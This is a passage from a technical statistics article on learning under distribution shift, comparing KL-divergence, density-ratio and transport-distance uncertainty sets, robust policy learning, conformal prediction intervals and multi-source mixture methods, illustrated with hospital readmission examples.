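| | Source | Limit at each x | Limit on the average | Limit on the joint distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk readmission rate | 2% | 7.8% | 6.8% | 5.1% |
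| High-risk readmission rate | 50% | 65.7% | 78.2% | 72.4% |
| Share of high-risk patients | 10% | 10% | 10% | 16.3% |
| Overall readmission rate | 6.8% | 13.6% | 14.0% | 16.0% |

Part of the rise under the joint limit comes from a larger share of high-risk patients. The target's unlabelled records would show the true share, so there is no reason to prepare for the worst one. Wang and colleagues object to joint limits because these limits allow distributions that cannot occur if only p(Y|X) changes, which makes the resulting policies needlessly cautious.

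Limiting the divergence at each x and limiting its average give similar overall rates, 13.6% and 14.0%, but they allow very different rates for a single type of patient. If a type makes up a tenth of the patients and has a source rate of 10%, an average limit of 0.01 allows all the divergence to fall on that type. Its divergence can then be 0.01/0.1 = 0.1, and its rate can reach about 25.7%. If the limit of 0.01 applies at each x, the rate can reach only about 14.5%. For the same source rate, the average limit allows a rate of 69% for a type that makes up a hundredth of the patients, and 100% for one that makes up less than about 0.43%.

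A limit at each x thus protects small groups, but it is a much stronger assumption. It fails if even one type of patient changes by more than δ, and with dozens of input variables, almost no exact combination of values occurs often enough to check. A limit on the average can hold even if a few rare types change a lot. But it barely constrains those types, so it suits someone who cares about the overall risk more than someone who must answer for each group.

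The limit at each x also simplifies learning. If the predictor may take any value at each x, the best robust prediction for one type of patient doesn't depend on the other types or on the target's mix of patients. *Learning from a Biased Sample* (Sahoo, Lei and Wager, 2022) proves this for a related assumption, which limits the density ratio of the outcome at each x. If the predictor is restricted, for example to a straight line, a better fit for one type may mean a worse fit for another, so learning requires knowing the target's mix.

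Sahoo and colleagues also show that a joint limit can be too cautious for some types of case and offer no protection for others. In their example, one type makes up a quarter of the cases and has outcomes of 4 or −4, while the other has outcomes of 10 or −10. The positive outcome has probability 2/3 in both types, and the loss is squared error. Ordinary learning predicts the means, 1.33 and 3.33. Since positive outcomes may be overrepresented in the data, a cautious predictor should move both predictions towards zero.

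If the density ratio at each x lies between 0.8 and 1.25, the robust predictions are 0.67 and 1.67, half the ordinary ones. The same limits on the joint density ratio give 1.33 and 2.19. The type with small outcomes keeps its ordinary prediction, and so gets no protection, because the errors for the other type are larger and the joint worst case shifts weight towards them. When the limits widen to 2/3 and 1.5, the joint predictions are 1.33 and 1.00. The type with the higher mean now has the lower prediction, although in both types the positive outcome is twice as likely as the negative one.

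### What a KL bound leaves out

A KL bound rules out some changes entirely and counts others as small. The table compares it with three alternatives, all set so that a source rate of 10% can rise to about 20%. Transport distance, also called Wasserstein distance, measures how much probability must move and how far. For a yes/no outcome, it is the difference between the source and target rates.

| Source rate | KL divergence at most 0.05 | KL divergence in the reverse direction at most 0.05 | Density ratio between 1/2 and 2 | Transport distance at most 0.10 |
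|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 4.9% | 0% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 2.3% | 5.4% | 0.2% | 10.1% |
| 1% | 5.5% | 7.8% | 2% | 11% |
| 10% | 20.7% | 22.0% | 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 65.7% | 65.4% | 75% | 60% |

For each x, an outcome with probability zero at the source keeps probability zero at the target under any finite KL radius, as the first row shows. If patients with a negative test have no chance of readmission at the source, their worst-case readmission rate at the target is also 0%. Every finite radius therefore excludes the swapped labels of the earlier example.

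A KL bound gives a strong guarantee when it holds, but it is a strong assumption. If the inputs determine the label exactly, any finite KL radius means assuming that p(Y|X) does not change. If they nearly determine it, p(Y|X) can change only a little. At a radius of 0.05, a source rate of 0.1% can rise by 2.2 percentage points, while a rate of 50% can rise by 15.7. The assumption may suit clear photographs of cats and dogs, but it would not suit a hospital that starts readmitting patients for a planned second treatment that none of the sources offered.

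The order of the two distributions matters most for these rare outcomes. Reversing it gives D(P||Q), which can be finite even when Q allows an outcome that P rules out. Limiting D(P||Q) to δ lets such an outcome appear with probability up to 1 − e^{−δ}, or 4.9% at δ = 0.05, but every outcome that occurs at the source must remain possible at the target. For rates near 50%, the two directions give almost the same answer.

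The reverse limit also has a serious weakness, because it restricts the probability of a new outcome but not the size of its loss. If the loss is unbounded, the worst case can be infinite even when the source is normal. D(Q||P) also equals the extra log loss from using the source model on the target, while D(P||Q) equals the extra log loss from using the target model on the source, which is rarely of interest.

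### Density ratios and transport distance

Sahoo and colleagues require the density ratio at each x and y to lie between 1/Γ and Γ, for some Γ of at least 1. They derive this bound by supposing that the source data are a survey to which not everyone replies. The chance of replying may depend on X in almost any way. Among people with the same X, it may also depend on Y, but only within a factor of Γ of their average. The paper's motivating case is the Household Pulse Survey, an online survey that gave implausibly high rates of anxiety and depression in the United States during the pandemic. A survey specialist may have a view on how much more readily anxious people reply than others of the same age and education.

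For a continuous loss, the worst case gives weight Γ to the fraction 1/(Γ + 1) of outcomes with the highest losses and weight 1/Γ to the rest. With Γ = 2, the worst third of outcomes becomes twice as probable and the other two-thirds half as probable. An exponential tilt, by contrast, keeps increasing the weight as the loss rises.

This difference matters for rare, severe outcomes. Raising a probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 has a KL divergence of only 0.036, because the outcome remains rare. A KL radius of 0.05 allows this change, while a density ratio of at most 2 allows an increase only to 2 in 10,000. Conversely, a density ratio of at most Γ implies a KL divergence of at most log Γ, since KL divergence is an average of the log ratio. The density-ratio limit also deals with heavy tails, because the worst-case average of a nonnegative loss is at most Γ times its source average. The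 choice between the two limits depends on whether rare outcomes could plausibly become many times more common. If they could, as with an infection that spreads, limiting the density ratio to 2 would understate the risk.

Neither limit accounts for how similar two outcomes are. Suppose source patients stay at most 30 days, and 1% of target patients stay 31. The KL divergence and the density ratio are then both infinite. But if that 1% would otherwise have stayed 30 days, the transport distance is only 0.01 days, because the two distributions differ by moving 1% of patients by one day.

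Transport distance also requires a distance between outcomes and a loss that changes at a limited rate as the outcome changes. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the joint distribution and bounds how much worse a robust decision performs on the target than the best decision for that target. The bound has a term proportional to the distance between the target and the nearest distribution in the uncertainty set, a penalty that grows with the set's radius, and a remainder that does not depend on the radius. Once the radius is large enough to include the target, the distance term is zero, and increasing the radius further only adds to the penalty. The bound for an ordinary learner has no such penalty but grows with the full distance from source to target.

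Because a transport limit lets outcomes move, it also admits impossible ones, such as negative lengths of stay when the number line is unrestricted. Brenner and Amin (2026), in *Adaptive Scenario Generation for KL-DRO Around a Learned Density Model*, point out that a decision-maker then gives up performance to guard against events that the real process cannot produce. A KL limit around the raw records has the opposite defect. It can only reweight recorded outcomes, so a possible outcome that happens to be missing from a small sample gets probability zero.

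Their remedy is to fit a probability model to the records and use it as the reference P. The worst case can then include an unrecorded outcome, and the divergence this adds depends on how probable the model makes that outcome. This lowered costs under distribution shift on a stock-ordering problem and a power-grid investment problem, and left them about the same without shift. The gain appeared when records were scarce and the model captured structure that let it extrapolate. The method no longer assumes that unseen outcomes can't occur, but it relies on the model's estimate of how often they do, so if the model is wrong about the tail, the worst case will be wrong there too.

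### When the robust classifier is the ordinary one

Training against the worst case may produce the same classifier as ordinary training. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, prove this for the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, when the limit is on how far the joint distribution may change.

The readmission example shows why. When the loss takes only two values, the joint worst case depends on the classifier only through its source error rate e. It is the largest error rate q whose divergence from e is at most δ. Since q increases with e, minimising the source error rate also minimises the worst case.

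The exact condition is that the worst-case error stays below 100%. The worst case is 100% for every classifier whose error rate is at least exp(−δ), so it cannot distinguish between them. With δ = 0.5 this threshold is about 61%, so a useful classifier will almost always meet the condition. Hu and Hong had proved the corresponding result for any problem of minimising the probability of an unwanted event.

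The 0-1 loss is hard to optimise, so in practice training uses a surrogate, a smoother loss such as cross-entropy (also called log loss). Hu and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and a fully flexible model, robust training with the standard surrogates still has a solution that gives each case the label most probable at the source. With a finite sample and yes/no labels, a solution of the robust problem also solves an ordinary training problem with a steeper loss, which puts more emphasis on the cases with the largest errors. The steeper loss makes the classifier more sensitive to mislabelled records and other outliers, but it does not change what the classifier is trained to predict.

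The experiments agree with the theory. With linear models and a KL radius of 0.5, joint robust training had a higher average test error than ordinary training on all eight datasets, though the gap was sometimes slight. For land-use labels from satellite data, the error was 30.8% with joint robust training and 25.2% with ordinary training. By the theorem, a higher error at the source also means a higher worst-case error within the joint limit, so the robust method did worse on the criterion it was meant to improve.

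Hu and colleagues attribute the result to an uncertainty set that allows every combination of x and y to be reweighted separately. They propose dividing the training cases into groups, keeping the distribution within each group fixed and letting only the group proportions change. The worst case then depends on how errors are spread across groups. For small changes measured by the Pearson divergence instead of the KL divergence, it equals the ordinary error plus √δ times the standard deviation of the group error rates. Making the error rates more even across groups can therefore lower the worst case.

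On a census task of predicting high incomes, grouping by label cut the worst-case error from 30.4% to 19.1% but raised the ordinary error from 15.3% to 18.7%. The method optimised a surrogate for this same worst case, so the experiment shows that the optimisation works, but it doesn't test whether real targets differ from the source only in their group proportions.

A limit at each x does not avoid the problem either if the classifier can assign any label at each x. For each type, it would assign the label with the lower worst-case error, which is always the label with the lower source error. A restricted classifier can behave differently because it has to trade errors on one type against errors on another, and the worst-case error does not rise in proportion to the source error.

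Predicted probabilities do change. For a patient type with a source rate of 10% and a radius of 0.05, the prediction with the lowest worst-case log loss is 20.7%, the permitted rate closest to 50%. Compared with predicting 10%, it lowers the expected log loss by 0.05 if the rate rises to 20.7%, and raises it by 0.041 if the rate stays at 10%. A classifier would label these patients "will not return" under either prediction, since both are below 50%. The KL bound is therefore most useful when someone will use the probabilities themselves, for instance to decide how many beds to keep free.

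## Learning from data under a KL bound

The worst-case formulas so far treat the source distribution P as known, but a hospital has only a sample of records. Suppose it must use them to choose between a home visit and a phone call for each patient it discharges. Each record holds the patient's inputs X, the hospital's action A and an outcome Y, which is 1 if the patient stayed out of hospital and 0 otherwise. A higher Y is now better, so the worst case is the lowest average of Y that the KL bound allows. The hospital wants the policy that makes this lowest average as high as possible.

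Each record contains only the outcome of the action taken, so the learner needs two more assumptions, both standard in this field. Among patients with the same X, the choice of action must be unrelated to how they would fare under either one. The probability of each action given x, called its propensity, must also be at least some ε > 0 for every x. A randomised trial satisfies both assumptions by design.

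### Averages within each type of patient

If there are few types of patient and many records of each, the learner can handle each type separately, as *Factored DRO* (Mu, Chandak and colleagues, 2022) does. For each combination of type and action, the method averages e^{−Y/α} over the matching records, where α is 1/t in the earlier notation, and searches for the α that gives the worst-case mean. It then applies a second KL limit, with its own radius, to the mix of patients. With n records, the error of the estimated worst case shrinks in proportion to √(log n/n), but the guarantee weakens as the rarest combination gets rarer.

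With inputs such as age and blood pressure, almost every patient is unique, so averaging over matching records usually means using one person's outcome. Mu and colleagues note that grouping patients coarsely makes the results too cautious, while grouping them finely leaves too few records in each group. They instead use a regression to predict the first five powers of Y, then combine the predictions in a Taylor series for e^{−Y/α}. They don't claim the same guarantee for this version. For an outcome of 1, the series gives 0.367 at α = 1, where the exact value is 0.368. At α = 0.5 it gives 0.067 instead of 0.135, and at α = 0.1 it gives −542, although the exact value is positive. Larger radii require smaller values of α, so the approximation is least reliable when the assumed shift is large.

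The experiments in *Factored DRO* mostly concern changes in p(X), and the main ones use a radius of only 0.001 for p(Y|X). In the one test where only the rewards changed, separate limits and a single joint limit both did well.

### Two unknown functions of x

To handle inputs that rarely repeat, Wang and colleagues start from a version of the dual with two multipliers, α and η. For patients with input x who receive a given action, the lowest permitted mean of Y is

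−min over α and η of E[α e^{−(Y+η)/α − 1} + η + αδ | X = x]

The multiplier α sets how steep the exponential tilt is, and η makes the tilted probabilities sum to one. Solving for η gives back the earlier formula, which has only one number to search over. But that formula contains the logarithm of an average over patients with the same x, so estimating it directly requires several such patients. In the version with η, the expression in brackets is a loss that the learner can compute from one record, so it can fit α(x) and η(x) as smooth functions across all patients, much as in an ordinary regression.

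Both functions are unknown, and they can vary a lot. In the earlier example of low-risk and high-risk patients, with readmission rates of 2% and 50% and a limit of 0.05 at each x, the best t is about 1.4 for the first group and 0.65 for the second. Learning a function of unknown shape is slow. If the multipliers have p derivatives and there are d inputs, the error of Wang and colleagues' fit shrinks at the rate (log n/n)^{p/(2p+d)}. With five inputs and three derivatives, the exponent is 3/11, so halving the error takes about 13 times as many records, ignoring the logarithm, compared with four times as many for an ordinary average. An estimate that plugs in the fitted multipliers typically converges more slowly than 1/√n as a result.

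Two properties of the dual limit the harm from errors in the multipliers. First, the dual gives a valid bound at any values of the multipliers, so on fresh records a wrong multiplier makes the estimate too pessimistic on average, never too optimistic. Second, the objective is flat at its minimum, so small errors have very small effects. For a source readmission rate of 10% and a radius of 0.05, the worst-case rate is 20.7%. The computed bound rises by 0.06 percentage points if t is 10% too high, by 0.24 points if it is 20% too high, and by about 4 points if it is twice the correct value.

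The first property fails if the learner fits the multipliers and evaluates the bound on the same records. The minimisation then fits the multipliers to chance patterns in those records, which makes the worst case look better than it is.

### Three folds and a correction

Wang and colleagues therefore give separate tasks to separate parts of the data:

1. Split the records at random into three equal folds.
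2. On one fold, estimate the propensities and, for each action, the functions α(x) and η(x).
3. On another fold, use the fitted multipliers to compute each record's dual loss, G. Then regress G on X for each action, which gives a predicted loss g(x).
4. On the remaining fold, compute the quantity below for each patient, average it and reverse the sign. The result is the estimated worst-case mean of Y under a policy π.
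5. Rotate the folds so that each takes every role, and average the three estimates.

The quantity in the fourth step is

g(X) + (G − g(X)) / (estimated propensity of A), with the second term included only if A = π(X)

The first term is the regression's prediction for the action the policy would choose. The second term corrects this prediction using the records of patients who received that action. Suppose that G averages 0.30 for one type of patient given home visits, but the regression predicts 0.40. Half of these patients received a visit, but the estimated propensity is 0.55. The corrected estimate is 0.40 + (0.50/0.55) × (0.30 − 0.40) = 0.309, so the error falls from 0.10 to 0.009. The two errors multiply, so the correction removes the error completely if either the regression or the propensity is exactly right. Statisticians call such an estimator doubly robust.

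For the whole procedure to reach the 1/√n rate, the product of these two errors must shrink faster than 1/√n, and the error of the multipliers must shrink faster than n^{−1/4}. By the rate given above, the second condition holds only if p > d/2. With five inputs, the multipliers must have more than 2.5 derivatives, which is plausible, but with fifty inputs they must have more than 25. The theory then helps only if the multipliers have some simpler structure.

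If the conditions hold, the estimate for a fixed policy is approximately normal around the true worst-case value, so the hospital can compute a confidence interval for that value. Choosing a policy means comparing very many, and fitting new multipliers for each would be impossible. Wang and colleagues instead fit the multipliers once per action, which is enough for every policy because the multipliers at x depend on the policy only through the action it assigns there. They then search for the decision tree with the highest estimated worst-case mean.

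### What the matching bounds guarantee

The regret of a learned policy is the gap between its worst-case mean and that of the best policy in the class Π. Wang and colleagues prove that, for large enough n and with probability at least 1 − β,

regret ≤ (C/√n) × (65 + 8κ(Π) + √log(1/β))

Here κ(Π) measures how rich the class is, and C depends on the radius, the range of the multipliers and the minimum propensity ε. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better on every distribution. For any learner there is a source distribution on which the expected regret is at least

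(1/120) × √(N/(nε))

where N, the Natarajan dimension, is the largest number of inputs at which the class can switch freely between two actions. This lower bound assumes that δ is at most 0.2, n at least N² and N at least 4/(9ε).

The two bounds depend on n in the same way, but their constants differ greatly. Suppose the hospital assigned two actions equally often, readmission rates are 10% and the radius is 0.05. Even without the terms for κ(Π) and β, the upper bound stays above 1, the largest regret possible, until there are about 12 million records. With 7,500 records and N = 10, the lower bound is about 0.0004. The theorems therefore show how fast the regret shrinks as records accumulate, but a hospital can't use them to calculate how good its policy is.

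Mandal (2026) points out in *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* that the lower bound also describes the hardest distributions. If few people have a treatment effect close to zero, choosing the right action is easier, and regret can shrink faster than 1/√n. Under one standard version of this condition, it shrinks at about n^{−2/3}. Mandal proves this for shifts in p(X) that leave the treatment effect at each x unchanged, so it remains to be shown whether the same rate holds when p(Y|X) shifts.

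### A large gap under one test and a small gap under another

Wang and colleagues compared their method with an adapted version of the one in *Distributionally Robust Batch Contextual Bandits* (2020), which limits the KL divergence of the joint distribution. Their simulation has five inputs and three actions, whose rewards are normally distributed with standard deviations of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. They scored the learned policies in two ways. The first score is the worst-case mean reward when p(Y|X) may change by a KL divergence of up to δ at each x. The second is the lowest average reward across 100 test sets, which they built by randomly changing the reward distributions, each by a divergence of exactly δ.

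| Score | δ | Records | Limit on p(Y\|X) | Joint limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.05 | 7,500 | 0.227 | 0.055 |
| Worst case | 0.05 | 19,500 | 0.231 | 0.066 |
| Worst case | 0.1 | 19,500 | 0.168 | 0.062 |
| Worst case | 0.2 | 19,500 | 0.083 | 0.022 |
| Lowest of 100 random shifts | 0.1 | 7,500 | 0.208 | 0.188 |
| Lowest of 100 random shifts | 0.1 | 19,500 | 0.217 | 0.202 |

At δ = 0.1 and 19,500 records, the gap is 0.106 in the worst case and 0.015 under random shifts, about a seventh as large. The smaller gap still exceeds the reported margins of error, 0.003 and 0.004.

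The first score is the quantity that Wang and colleagues' method maximises, while the joint method maximises something else. A high score shows that the estimation and the search work, which was not obvious in advance. But it doesn't show that the policy will do well after a real change, unless real changes resemble the worst case. For a normal reward, the worst case lowers the mean by σ√(2δ), so the method penalises noisy actions. At δ = 0.05, it chooses an action with a standard deviation of 0.2 over one with 0.8 unless the noisier action's mean is at least 0.19 higher. This is worthwhile if the change lowers the mean reward of noisy actions most, but otherwise the hospital gives up average reward for little protection.

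Random shifts are also an unrealistic test because they can offset each other, whereas a real change, such as a recession or a new discharge policy, tends to push many people's outcomes in the same direction. The practical benefit may well lie between the two gaps, but neither experiment can show where.

Wang and colleagues also used data from a French trial that randomly assigned unemployed people to intensive counselling, run either by a public agency or by private ones. The outcome was whether a person found work within six months. Their method again had a higher worst-case score than the joint method at every radius they tried. These scores come from records of the same trial, so they do not test the policy in a later year or another country.

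The French result is also hard to interpret because the outcome is yes or no. As with classifiers under the 0-1 loss, a KL limit at each x does not change the best policy if the policy may choose freely at each x, and a joint limit does not change the ranking of policies. Mu and colleagues saw this in their experiments with yes/no rewards, where the joint method learned the ordinary policy. The difference in the French data must therefore come from the restriction to decision trees or from better estimation. Wang and colleagues compared their method only with the joint one. A comparison with an ordinary policy, learned with the same correction but no KL bound, would have helped separate these explanations.

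### Prediction intervals

A hospital may want a range for each patient's outcome instead of a decision. Conformal prediction turns any predictor into intervals with a stated coverage, the probability that the interval contains the true outcome. The learner fits a predictor on half of the source records and computes the predictor's absolute errors on the other half, called the calibration records. For 80% coverage, the interval is the prediction plus or minus roughly the 80th percentile of those errors. The coverage guarantee holds for any predictor, but it requires source and target to have the same distribution.

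Ai and Ren (2024), in *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, handle shifts in p(X) and p(Y|X) separately. To estimate the shift in p(X), they train a classifier to tell source inputs from unlabelled target inputs, then weight the calibration errors accordingly. For p(Y|X), they assume a KL divergence of at most δ at each x and use a higher percentile of the weighted errors to allow for that shift.

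The limits that Hu and Hong computed for complication rates also apply to the rate at which outcomes fall outside a prediction interval. To keep this miss rate below 10% at the target, a hospital must keep it below 6.3% at the source for a radius of 0.01, or below 3.1% for a radius of 0.05. For 90% coverage, it must therefore use the 93.7th or the 96.9th percentile. If the errors are normal, the intervals become about 13% wider for the smaller radius and 31% wider for the larger.

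The guarantee is exact when the weights are exact, but errors in the weights weaken it. If the estimated weights are off by 0.1 on average, relative to a mean weight of 1, the guaranteed coverage falls from 90% to about 84% at a radius of 0.01 and to about 81% at 0.05. For inputs that make the weights hard to estimate, Ai and Ren offer a doubly robust version, in which errors in the weights matter less if the learner also has a good model of the prediction errors.

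They tested the method on three datasets, with a coverage target of 80% and radii up to 0.04:

- A study of schoolchildren's attitudes to learning, with 10,391 students. The task was to predict how untreated students would have scored with the treatment. Ai and Ren simulated the outcomes and hid two inputs, which made p(Y|X) differ between the treated and untreated groups.
- US census data, where a model from New York predicted whether people in South Dakota earned over $50,000.
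- Two studies of how willing people are to share headlines about COVID-19, an original experiment and its replication.

On all three, ordinary conformal intervals covered the outcome less than 80% of the time. Weighting for p(X) was not enough to reach the target, although it helped in the census and COVID-19 data. Intervals that protected against any joint shift covered much more than 80% and were much wider than Ai and Ren's, which came close to the target over a wide range of radii. (For the census data, where the outcome is yes or no, width means the number of labels in the prediction set.)

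The joint method's weakness is clearest in one of Ai and Ren's simulations, where the change in p(X) alone has a KL divergence of 0.64. To allow for that and a further 0.01 in p(Y|X), the method must set its error threshold so high that only about one source case in 17,000 exceeds it. 1,000 calibration records are too few to estimate that threshold, so the interval becomes infinite.

In the same simulations, the new method's coverage was almost exactly 90% when its radius equalled the true one. This follows from the design. Ai and Ren made errors above 1.86 more common by a factor of 1.59, which raises a miss rate of 6.3% to 10%, the same change that the method allows for at a radius of 0.01. The census and COVID-19 data are better evidence because Ai and Ren did not choose those shifts. But the radius affects the intervals only through the percentile. For an 80% target, a radius of 0.04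 means using about the 90th percentile, so the intervals are the same as weighted intervals with a target of about 90% and no KL bound. The good coverage shows that this margin was large enough for those shifts, but not that the shifts stayed within the radius at every x.

Coverage is also an average over possible calibration samples. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, notes that even without any shift and with many calibration records, the deployed interval has less than the target coverage for about half of the possible samples, though the shortfall is usually small. A user who wants a guarantee for their own calibration sample needs to raise the percentile on top of any increase for p(Y|X).

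### Where estimation breaks down

When a hospital has few records for a patient type, its estimate of the worst case tends to be too low. Suppose it has 20 patients of some type, with a true readmission rate of 10%, and uses a KL radius of 0.05. The true worst-case rate is 20.7%. With probability 12%, none of the 20 is readmitted and the estimated worst case is 0%. With probability 27%, exactly one is readmitted and the estimate is 13.2%. Averaged over all samples, the estimate is 19.4%. Fitting smooth functions lets the hospital also use data from similar patients, but this works only if p(Y|X) changes gradually with x. A rule that gives extra care from the age of 75 would break that assumption.

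Extreme weights have a similar effect, because a few records determine the answer. If only 2% of some type of patient received a home visit, each of those records counts fifty times in the correction term. Wang and colleagues' upper bound on the regret grows in proportion to 1/ε.

The KL bound makes the problem worse for prediction intervals because it lowers the miss rate permitted at the source. The method reserves a share of the total weight for the new patient, whose error is unknown and could be infinite. If that share exceeds the permitted miss rate, the interval becomes infinitely wide, which affects the patients most unlike those at the source. With 1,000 calibration records of average weight 1 and a 90% coverage target, this happens to any patient with a weight above about 67 at a radius of 0.01, and above about 32 at a radius of 0.05.

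The largest weight can overstate the danger if few patients have it. In an example from Pournaderi, the variance that governs the weighted percentile is a quarter of its worst-case value. Looking at the whole distribution of weights can therefore keep an analyst from giving up on a method too soon.

Unbounded outcomes can make the worst-case mean hard to estimate even when it is finite. Wang and colleagues assume bounded rewards, and say that their results extend to rewards whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. Lengths of stay often have a heavier tail. If they follow an exponential distribution, the worst-case mean is finite for every radius. But once the radius reaches about 0.31, which allows the mean stay to double, e^{tℓ}, whose mean the learner must estimate, has infinite variance. A single very long stay can then dominate the estimate, and the usual confidence intervals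 are no longer valid. Ai and Ren's method avoids this problem because it uses only how often outcomes fall outside the interval, but it does not limit how far outside they fall.

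## Assuming the target is a mixture of the sources

A KL bound limits how far the target may move from one reference distribution, and someone has to choose the radius. With several sources, the differences between A, B and C show how p(Y|X) has varied so far, and we can instead assume that the target is a weighted average of the source distributions. This mixture assumption needs no radius, but we have to choose whether to mix the joint distributions of X and Y or only the conditionals p(Y|X), which are different assumptions.

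### Joint mixtures and conditional mixtures

Write p_l for the distribution at source l and q_l for its weight. In a joint mixture,

p_T(x, y) = Σ_l q_l p_l(x, y)

A merger of hospitals would produce such a target. Each patient comes from source l with probability q_l, and patients keep the outcomes they would have had there. In a conditional mixture,

p_T(y|x) = Σ_l q_l p_l(y|x)

while p_T(X) is whatever the target's unlabelled records show. This would describe a new hospital staffed by teams from the old ones, where each team treats the same share of every type of patient.

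A joint mixture also averages the conditionals, but with weights that depend on x:

p_T(y|x) = Σ_l w_l(x) p_l(y|x), where w_l(x) = q_l p_l(x) / Σ_k q_k p_k(x)

A source therefore counts for more among the types of patient it treats often. Suppose that hospitals A and C also treat a second type of patient:

| | A | C | Joint mixture, equal weights | Conditional mixture, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
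| Share of first type | 80% | 20% | 50% | Any |
| Readmission rate, first type | 10% | 18% | 11.6% | 14% |
| Readmission rate, second type | 40% | 20% | 24% | 30% |

If the target's records contain equal numbers of the two types, a joint mixture must have equal weights. The readmission rates for the two types are then 11.6% and 24%, or 17.8% overall, so there is no worst case to compute. Under a conditional mixture, the weights remain unknown, and the overall rate lies between 19% (all weight on C) and 25% (all weight on A). Because 17.8% is outside this range, no target with this mix of patients satisfies both assumptions.

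Unlabelled data can refute the joint assumption. For example, if 90% of the target's patients were of the first type, the target could not be a merger of A and C. The conditional assumption does not restrict p(X), so unlabelled data cannot test it. When all the environments have the same p(X), the two assumptions are equivalent and unlabelled data carry no information about the weights.

A conditional mixture is also restrictive because the weights must be the same for every type of patient. A target with readmission rates of 14% and 25% for the two types is not a conditional mixture, even though both rates lie between those of A and C, because the 14% requires a weight of 0.5 on C and the 25% requires 0.75. Three sources give only two free weights, however many types of patient there are.

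### The worst mixture is a single source

Fix a predictor f, and let R_l(f) be its risk if source l has all the weight. For joint mixtures this is the ordinary risk at source l. For conditional mixtures it is the risk for the target's inputs with outcomes drawn from p_l(Y|X). Expected loss is linear in the distribution, so the risk on a mixture is

R_q(f) = Σ_l q_l R_l(f)

A weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, and it equals that term when all the weight is on the source with the highest risk. The worst-case risk over the infinitely many mixtures is therefore the highest risk among the L sources.

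Group DRO chooses the predictor that minimizes this largest number. Sagawa and co-authors applied it to neural networks in 2019, using joint mixtures. Training alternates between giving more weight to the sources with high current losses and updating the network on the reweighted data. Ordinary training on pooled records weights each source by the number of records it supplied, so a hospital with ten times as many patients has ten times the influence, even if the target resembles a small hospital.

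The predictor that group DRO chooses is usually not the best one for any single source. Training typically stops where several sources tie for the highest risk and any change that lowers the risk on one of them raises it on another.

Conditional mixtures are harder to train on. The records from source l have inputs drawn from that source, but the risk R_l(f) is defined over the target's inputs, with outcomes following source l's p(Y|X). The learner has to reweight the records by the ratio of the target's input density to the source's, or combine models fitted at each source.

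### Combining predictors instead of records

Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2008), in *Domain Adaptation with Multiple Sources*, study a learner who has a predictor from each source but not the labelled records. Their example is speech recognition, where the original recordings may run to hundreds of gigabytes and no longer be available. Each source supplies its input distribution p_l(X) and a predictor h_l whose expected loss there is at most ε. The target's input distribution is a mixture of the sources' input distributions. A single rule determines the right answer in every environment, so p(Y|X) does not change. However, each predictor may be poor on inputs that are rare at its own source.

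Averaging the predictors can fail badly. Suppose one source contains only the input a, with correct answer 1, and another contains only the input b, with correct answer 0. A predictor that always outputs 1 makes no errors on the first source, and one that always outputs 0 makes no errors on the second. Any fixed average of the two outputs the same number z for both inputs. On a target with equal shares of a and b, its expected absolute error is (1 − z)/2 + z/2 = 1/2, whatever weights the average uses.

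Mansour and colleagues instead weight each predictor by how likely the input is to come from its source:

h_z(x) = Σ_l z_l p_l(x) h_l(x) / Σ_k z_k p_k(x)

In the example, this distribution-weighted rule outputs 1 for a and 0 for b, so it makes no errors. If the learner knows the target's weights and uses them as z, the rule's expected loss on the target is at most ε for any loss that is convex in the prediction. By convexity, the loss of h_z at x is at most the weighted average of the source predictors' losses at x. Multiplying by p_T(x) cancels the denominator of the weights, and summing over x leaves the sum over l of z_l times the expected loss of h_l on source l, which is at most ε.

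A learner that doesn't know the mixture weights could set all the z_l equal, but with k sources this only guarantees a loss of at most kε. For two sources and ε = 0.1, the loss can be as high as 0.19. Mansour and colleagues prove that better weights exist. Suppose some z gives the rule the same expected loss on every source. The loss is then the same on every mixture of the sources, including the mixture whose weights are z. On that mixture the rule uses the correct weights, so the loss is at most ε there and therefore on every other mixture. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which says that a continuous map from the set of possible mixture weights to itself leaves some point unmoved, shows that such a z exists up to an arbitrarily small error.

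The theorem does not give a way to find z, and the right z depends on the labelling rule, which the learner does not know exactly. A single z can work for every labelling rule consistent with the source predictors, but the error bound rises to 3ε, plus the same small error. Two such rules can differ by at most 2ε on any mixture, because the distribution-weighted rule with the correct weights is within ε of each. This step requires a loss that obeys the triangle inequality, such as absolute error but not squared error.

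The target's unlabelled inputs may reveal the weights, as they did for the merged hospital, and the guarantee is then ε again. The experiments in the paper also assume known weights. The task was to predict the star ratings of Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods, using simple language models to estimate how likely each text is in each category. On mixtures of these categories, the distribution-weighted rule had a lower squared error than both the individual predictors and their average. This supports the guarantee for known weights and shows that rough estimates of p_l(X) can be good enough, but the experiments don't test the results for unknown weights.

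All these guarantees need the common labelling rule. If the two environments in the earlier example of swapped labels were both sources, each would have a perfect predictor, so ε = 0, yet every classifier would misclassify half of the patients in an equal mixture. The formula is still useful when p(Y|X) differs between sources, because applying it to the source probabilities p_l(y|x) gives exactly the p(Y|X) of a joint mixture with weights z. However, it no longer guarantees a small loss.

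### The maximin predictor

If p(Y|X) differs and the weights are unknown, the learner needs a predictor that does acceptably for all of them. For numerical outcomes, Meinshausen and Bühlmann proposed in 2015 to maximise the worst-case gain over predicting zero. The gain at a target T is

G_T(f) = E_T[Y² − (Y − f(X))²]

For an outcome with mean zero, this is the variance that f explains. Their version used linear models and assumed the same p(X) everywhere. *Transfer Learning with Multi-source Data* (Guo, 2020) extended it to a target with its own p(X). *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Bühlmann and Guo, 2023) then extended it to any regression method, such as random forests or neural networks.

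The solution has a simple form. Let f_l(x) be the mean outcome at source l for input x, and let f_q = Σ_l q_l f_l be the mean under a conditional mixture with weights q. Expanding the square gives

G_q(f) = E[2f(X) f_q(X) − f(X)²]

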